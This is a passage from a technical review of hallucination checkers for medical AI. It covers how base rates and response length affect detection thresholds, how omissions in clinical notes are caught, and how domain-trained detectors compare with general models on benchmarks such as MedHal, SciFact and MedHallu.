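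When both checkers had to accept a claim, the score was within a point of the experts' score on both kinds of summary, and within about four points on answers from supplied passages. On answers from memory, it was half the experts' score, and the Wikipedia baseline came closest to the experts. The method that suited summaries therefore suited answers too, but only when the model had passages to work from. A single setting for all question answering would miss this difference.

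There were only twenty outputs per task, and, as in Vachhani and colleagues' study, matching averages do not show agreement on individual claims. The choice of checker also had a very large effect. With only the supplied passages as evidence, the LLM judge accepted 25.4% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's answers, while the classifier accepted 77.7%. Adding Wikipedia raised the judge's figure to 97.3% but the classifier's only to 78.2%.

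### Why the threshold depends on the base rate

A detector that works equally well on answers and summaries may still need a different threshold for each, because its precision depends on the base rate. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. For every 1,000 items it checks, the results would be:

| Base rate | Faulty items | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
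|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9% | 349 | 314 | 65 | 83% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1.47% | 15 | 13 | 99 | 12% |

In the RAGTruth test set, 34.9% of all responses contain unsupported content, and the rate for the two OpenAI models is close to 10%. Asgari and colleagues found a rate of 1.47% for sentences in clinical notes. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of the unsupported sentences would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% for half of its flags to be right.

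Base rates in RAGTruth range from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks, which is a reason to set thresholds by task, but they also range from 9.3% to 55.8% across the six models that wrote the responses. At the default threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on the two OpenAI models. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that anyone with a different base rate must set their own threshold. Knowing the task isn't enough to set it, because a hospital's base rate also changes when it switches to a more accurate model for the same task.

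The length of a response also affects which setting is suitable. Suppose a checker judges each sentence separately, flags the whole response if any sentence fails, and has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each sound sentence. If those mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 10% of sound one-sentence answers and 88% of sound 20-sentence summaries. To wrongly flag only 10% of those summaries, it could fail only about one sound sentence in 200. The same limit would apply to a 20-sentence answer, so this is a reason to adjust the setting for length rather than for the task.

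Errors can also be harder to detect in longer responses. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that detectors caught errors less often in longer medical answers. Length explained roughly 35% to 43% of the difference in detection between the models that wrote the answers. Some apparent differences between tasks could likewise be due to length.

### Explanations that the source doesn't contain

Some summaries are supposed to go beyond the source. A plain-language version of the ulcer patient's note might explain that *H. pylori* is a bacterium that can cause ulcers. If the doctor never told the patient that, a source-only checker will flag the explanation, even though the patient may well need it.

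*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' own authors. Annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanations, and 66% of those had no matching text in the scientific abstract. A strict checker that uses only the abstract as its source could therefore flag about 29% of the sentences in these expert-written summaries.

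Their system chooses the evidence separately for each sentence:

1. A trained classifier labels the sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. For a simplification, the system uses only the abstract as evidence. For an explanation, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference.
3. It turns the sentence into questions, answers them from the evidence and compares those answers with the sentence.

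Checking added explanations against outside references as well as the abstract raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.810. Retrieving references for every sentence instead of only for explanations lowered the overall AUROC from 0.964 to 0.932. A single summary may therefore need some sentences checked against the source alone and others against outside evidence as well.

The annotators agreed only moderately about which sentences were explanations (0.43 on a chance-corrected scale), so the system's first step relies on an unclear distinction. GPT-4o wrote the false versions of the sentences, and these may contain telltale wording like HaluEval's. On FareBio, a set of summaries by seven language models, the system scored only 0.661, lower than six of the seven other methods. You and Guo attribute the low score partly to incomplete labels and to the set having only 33 faulty summaries.

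### Finding what a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to detect than additions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often an LLM judge scored the faulty copy lower than the sound note, counting ties as half.

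Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where guessing would score 0.50. Telling the judge to look for missing information didn't solve the problem. The two yes-or-no judges given that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder because the judge can look up an invented fact in the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check.

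Their solution is to list what the note should contain and then look for each item:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

This pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt asking one model to do both the listing and the checking caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, for about a tenth of the cost. If one note in ten had an omission, about 50% of the pipeline's flags and 40% of the single prompt's would be correct. Both approaches missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

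The final rule flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On a held-out part of the benchmark, this caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the share of listed facts covered caught 7.6% with the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions.

Someone still has to decide which facts are critical. Two models that graded the same facts without written criteria barely agreed (0.177 on a chance-corrected scale), while two that used written criteria reached 0.662. A physician author regraded ten facts that had triggered flags. The physician first rated one critical, then six after reviewing more context, though all ten seemed clinically important. Including less serious facts would raise detection to 59.0% but also flag 35.7% of sound notes.

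Thresholds for omissions did not carry over to real notes either. The single prompt gave full marks to at least 90% of the sound notes in the benchmark, but to only 55.8% of the commercial scribes' notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error. Fox and colleagues had to set a new threshold to make the method usable on those notes.

Answers can omit things too, but the question limits what they must include. If a doctor asks what the patient is allergic to, the answer must include penicillin and can leave out the ibuprofen. A summary must include more, and what it must include depends on who will read it. Omission is the clearest reason to treat the two tasks differently, but it calls for an additional check, not just a new threshold.

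### A test that could settle the question

The studies so far don't separate the effect of the task from the effects of text length, source type and the base rate of unsupported claims. To separate them, researchers could have the same models write answers and summaries of similar length from the same documents. People would then label every claim and list the important omissions. The models should make the errors themselves, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising who wrote the text.

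The researchers could then compare three ways of setting the threshold: one value for everything, one for each task, and one that depends on length and base rate. If separate values for each task worked best on new documents, vendors would have good evidence for a task setting. If adjusting for length and base rate worked just as well, customers would be better off with a threshold they could change.

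Microsoft could test its own product more easily by running the same labelled texts through all four combinations of field and task, supplying the question each time, and publishing how many verdicts changed and how many of those changes were correct. A hospital with a few hundred labelled examples could run the same comparison before choosing the "Medical" setting.

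## Whether a checker must be trained for its field

A hospital can adapt a checker without relying on a product's "Medical" setting. It could train a detector on labelled medical claims, or keep a general detector and change only the threshold. It could also give a strong general model written rules and the patient's record, and ask it to judge each claim.

The best choice depends on why a general checker fails. If it can't distinguish supported medical claims from unsupported ones, it needs training or a replacement. If it ranks claims correctly but flags too many, a new threshold is enough. If it applies the wrong standard, as Vachhani and colleagues' literal judge did when it rejected "emesis" for "vomiting", clearer rules may solve the problem.

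### A general detector on biomedical claims

In September 2026, Chundru and Biswas ran their HaluEval-trained entailment classifier on SciFact's claims from scientific papers. They compared it with three detectors trained on 484 SciFact claims, each paired with evidence from an abstract. One of these detectors started from PubMedBERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of unlabelled medical text.

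| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval classifier, unchanged | 34.9% | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Same base model, trained only on SciFact | 60.4% | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| HaluEval classifier, then trained on SciFact | 47.2% | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on SciFact | 76.4% | 0.627 | 0.808 |

The unchanged classifier was useless on these claims. Its scores in the first row, an accuracy of 34.9% and an F1 of 0.517, are exactly what a program that flagged everything would get if the evidence contradicted 37 of the 106 test items.

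With so few items, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. That is too wide to rank the two middle detectors, but the gap between 0.515 and 0.808 is hard to attribute to chance. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the text used for pre-training matters more than the labelled examples. But 484 examples may also have been too few for the general base model. On HaluEval, the same model had an F1 of only 0.01 after training on 2,100 examples, but 0.70 after 5,300.

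They estimate that a usable detector in a new field needs about 5,000 labelled examples. Chung and colleagues' clinicians took about two and a half minutes per verdict, so labelling 5,000 claims once each would take them about 210 hours.

The general classifier may also have failed because of its training data. HaluEval's false answers differ from its correct ones in length and wording, and a classifier that had learned those cues would find none of them in SciFact. Chundru and Biswas didn't test a general language model on the same claims, but Deka and Singh tested language models on health claims, including some from SciFact. When given good evidence, the models scored within 0.05 of the trained classifiers' macro-F1.

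The SciFact test also left out claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. In Chen and colleagues' medical answers, evidence that didn't settle the claim was about ten times as common as evidence that refuted it. A detector that has learned to spot contradictions could still pass an invented family history of cancer, because nothing in the transcript conflicts with it.

### Training on several medical tasks

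Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, built a much larger training set, with 828,974 statements from five existing medical datasets. They made the false statements in a different way for each task:

- For exam questions, a language model turned the question and a wrong option into a statement.
- For clinical notes, they paired a detail from one patient's note, such as an age, with another patient's note.
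- For summaries of research papers, a language model rewrote one sentence to contradict the paper.
- For pairs of sentences that already had labels, they kept the contradictions and dropped the neutral pairs.

Two of the researchers, both doctoral students in medicine, checked 400 statements and on average judged 91% of the labels correct. But a statement was labeled factual if either the supplied text or established medical knowledge verified it, so a detector trained on these labels may not follow a hospital's rule that only the transcript counts as support.

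Lamarche and colleagues trained several models on this data and tested them on MedHal's own test set and three human-labelled sets. Two of the labelled sets, one of conversation summaries and one of patient-record summaries, contain errors that language models made on their own. The third contains clinical notes in which medical students planted errors. The scores are macro-F1 over sound and faulty statements.

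| Model | MedHal's test set | Conversation summaries | Planted errors | Patient-record summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on MedHal | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on MedHal | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| HallOumi 8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| HallOumi 8B, trained on MedHal | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
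| FaithLens | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Training greatly improved every model's score on MedHal's own test set, but Llama and Qwen did no better on the conversation summaries after training. The trained models all scored 0.98 on the planted errors. HallOumi, which its developers had already trained to verify claims in general text, improved on all three outside sets. Medical examples may therefore be most useful to a model that has already learned to check claims.

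FaithLens, a general detector with no MedHal training, scored highest on the conversation summaries but among the lowest on the patient-record summaries. The conversation set has only 170 statements, and the other models' scores have a margin of error of about 0.07, so FaithLens's lead over HallOumi could be due to chance. Still, the two detectors ranked in opposite order on the two sets of medical summaries, which makes it hard to recommend either for medicine as a whole.

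The conversation set omits the hardest cases. Clinical experts had sorted its statements into hallucinations, misunderstandings, inferences and statements with no error, but Lamarche and colleagues kept only the error-free statements and the most severe hallucinations. The scores therefore don't show how a trained detector would treat an inferred diagnosis such as "Peptic ulcer disease".

### Detectors that read a model's neurons

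Some detectors look for signs of error inside the model that writes the answer, without using the evidence. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such a detector works outside the field it was trained on. They used five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six non-medical fields.

The study estimated how much each neuron, a single unit in the model's network, contributes to the result by multiplying its activation by the size of the weights that carry its output onward. A simple classifier then picked out a small set of neurons whose contributions predicted wrong answers. The study trained one classifier per field for each model and tested it on all six fields. The table gives the average AUROC across the five models.

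| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

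The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. Some transferred detectors were worse than guessing. On one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave right answers a higher error score than wrong ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.790, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples from the new field.

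Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neuron-based detectors need separate calibration for each field. However, their tests differ in question type as well as field. The model classifies the sentiment of a sentence in the finance test, decides whether a program has a security flaw in the code test, and answers a factual question in the general test. Transfer worked best between law and science, which they attribute to shared logical reasoning. But both tests are multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have learned signs of a wrong choice rather than of a failure in reasoning. Using the same question format in every field would distinguish the effect of field from that of format.

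The study also counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong sentiment label, so it is weak evidence about a checker that compares a clinical note with a transcript. Such a checker doesn't need information about the writing model's internal behavior, and a hospital that buys a scribe usually can't access the model's neurons.

### What a new threshold can repair

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested how well a detection threshold transfers from one field to another. Four small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), Natural Questions (real search queries) and TruthfulQA. Six detection methods scored the 600 answers. For each method, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three.

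The base rate of wrong answers was 2.5% for ARC, 74% for Natural Questions and 93% for TruthfulQA. The first three rows below give Cherif's average F1 scores. The last row gives the F1 of a program that flags every answer, which follows from the base rates.

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
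| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif attributes most of the failed transfer to the base rates and concludes that each field needs its own threshold. The last row supports this explanation, since thresholds from the two error-filled datasets did about as badly on ARC as flagging every answer. It also shows that the high scores don't indicate successful transfer. A threshold from Natural Questions scored 0.85 on TruthfulQA, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.96.

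Base rates can't explain all of the study's results, because the average AUROC also varied, from 0.545 on Natural Questions to 0.660 on ARC, although the ARC figure is based on only five wrong answers. One method, an entailment classifier, scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA but 0.41 on Natural Questions, where no threshold would make it useful.

A new threshold couldn't have fixed the general classifier on SciFact or most of the transferred neuron detectors. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and their scores ordered the claims almost at random. At an AUROC of 0.515, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the contradicted claims would typically also flag almost 80% of the supported ones. A higher threshold would have stopped the SciFact classifier from flagging everything, but its remaining flags would have been little better than random.

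The threshold better explains the trouble Fox and colleagues had with omissions, since changing it made their single prompt usable on commercial notes.

Base rates still vary between fields in stronger models, though not always. *HalluHard* (2026) measured hallucination rates in long conversations with models from late 2025. With web search, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had rates of 15.8% on coding, 35.6% on legal cases, 48.8% on medical guidelines and 52.6% on research questions. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had rates between 29.0% and 33.0% in all four fields, but without search its rates ranged from 25.7% to 85.6%. Turning on search or changing the model can therefore make a threshold unsuitable.

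### General models with and without evidence

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early comparison of general and medical models as checkers. It pairs each of 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA with a false answer written by a language model. Three other models then compared each false answer with the correct one. A false answer that fooled all three counted as "hard".

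The tested models classified answers as hallucinated or not, first given only the question and then also given the research passage on which the correct answer was based. The averages below leave out GPT-4o because it was much larger than the medical models.

| Model | F1 without the passage | F1 with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all items | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o, hard items | 0.625 | 0.811 |
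| Nine other general models, average | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Four medical models, average | 0.522 | 0.660 |

These models are now old, and the scores without the passage were poor even at the time. If half the answers are false, as in HaluEval, flagging every answer would score higher than GPT-4o did on the hard items.

General and medical models scored almost the same without the passage, with the medical ones slightly ahead on hard items (0.449 against 0.412). The general models improved much more when given the passage. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern. UltraMedical, the version with extra medical training, scored higher than the standard version without the passage (0.619 against 0.522) but lower with it (0.773 against 0.797). Medical training seems to have helped mainly when the model had to rely on memory, which a checker with a transcript or a patient record doesn't have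 to do.

Pandit and colleagues write that every model benefited from the passage, but in their results the score of OpenBioLLM, a medical model, fell from 0.484 to 0.424.

The size of the benefit from supplying the passage is partly an artefact, because the passage completes an incomplete question as well as providing evidence. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that many MedHallu answers can't be understood without the passage, because PubMedQA's answers often refer directly to a study's results. A judge who reads that "the treatment group improved more", for example, needs to know which treatment and which study.

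Some of the answers labeled false in MedHallu, the dataset by Pandit and colleagues, are true. The example for its incomplete information category is "Penicillin kills bacteria", given in answer to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. A checker that judges claims should accept that answer. Another category, which makes up 76% of the dataset, covers answers that misread the question. Its example gives accurate facts about vitamin C but doesn't say whether the vitamin helps patients with sepsis. MedHallu therefore measures relevance and completeness as well as support.

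Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". GPT-4o raised its F1 from 0.737 to 0.795 but gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of the items. Qwen2.5 14B improved from 0.619 to 0.762 and decided only 27.9%. The medical models rarely used the option, and OpenBioLLM decided 99.7% of the items, so its score barely changed. The option is useful if somebody can review the undecided claims. At GPT-4o's rate, a hospital checking 1,000 claims would have about 660 left for people to review.

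A more recent result suggests that MedHallu remains difficult for some systems. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety layer for chatbots that patients use, includes an agent that rates each answer's risk of hallucination from 1 to 5. On 200 MedHallu samples, the agent had an F1 of 0.785 and an AUROC of 0.770. It reliably caught invented mechanisms but was less likely to catch plausible errors, which a busy doctor is also most likely to miss.

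None of these tests gave the models both a field's rules and its evidence. A hospital can change written rules quickly. If it decides that a diagnosis still under investigation must appear as "suspected", it can add that rule to a judge's instructions, whereas a trained detector would need new labels. Composo's judge effectively applies this rule already. But instructions can also change results more than intended, as Fox and colleagues' lenient review showed, so a hospital would have to test each revision on labelled claims before using it.

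### Writing and checking are different skills

People sometimes cite studies of how often medical models hallucinate as an argument against specialised checkers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that newer general models such as o3-mini hallucinated less than medical models when answering medical questions. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) puts the median share of responses without hallucinations at 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical models, and advises hospitals not to treat specialisation as a sign of reliability.

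That advice is sensible for choosing a model to write notes or answer patients, but it may not apply to choosing a model to check those notes and answers. A writer has to produce the right statement, often from memory, while a checker is given both the statement and the evidence. A model that invents drug doses when it writes may still notice that the dose in a note differs from the one in the transcript.

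The comparison also mixes specialisation with age. Kim and colleagues grouped their medical models, which included Meditron and Med-Alpaca from 2023, with the older models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer medical models with the general models they came from, scoring each model by how often it beat the others across a set of medical tests. Medical training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.461 to 0.502 and that of the 4B version from 0.321 to 0.378. But Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its general counterpart on questions with checkable answers, though better on open-ended ones. These tests mostly measure how well models answer medical questions, so they provide no more direct evidence about checking than Kim and colleagues' results do.

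### Comparing the options at the same false-alarm rate

A hospital needs a comparison between a detector trained for its field and a current general model given that field's rules and evidence. Lamarche and colleagues come closest, but their largest general model was Llama 3 70B, and they didn't give the models a hospital's rules.

A better test would use notes containing errors that models made on their own. Clinicians would label every claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed under a written standard, and separately mark claims that depend on inference. The researchers would then run a general detector with a threshold set on local examples, a detector trained on medical claims, and a strong general model. They would run the general model twice, once with a short instruction and once with the full rules, to measure how much the rules contribute.

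A fair comparison would also require the checkers to raise false alarms at the same rate. Suppose the general model catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 4% of the supported ones, while the trained detector catches 80% and wrongly flags 12%. These figures don't show which is better, because the detector may catch more only by flagging more. The researchers could raise the detector's threshold until it also wrongly flags 4%, which is easier than adjusting the general model, since that model may return only a yes or a no. The detector is the better checker at that rate if it still catches more than 70% of the unsupported claims.

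Such a test would take a lot of clinicians' time. Measuring a catch rate of about 70% to within five percentage points takes roughly 300 unsupported claims. Asgari and colleagues found such claims in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 sentences to find 300. They could read fewer if the notes came from a less accurate model, but that model's errors might be easier to catch.

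If the general model did better only when given the full rules, a hospital's clinicians would make better use of their time by writing and testing rules than by labelling thousands of training examples. If the trained detector did better, the researchers should repeat the test at a second hospital before recommending it, because the detector may have learned the first hospital's abbreviations and note formats rather than medicine.
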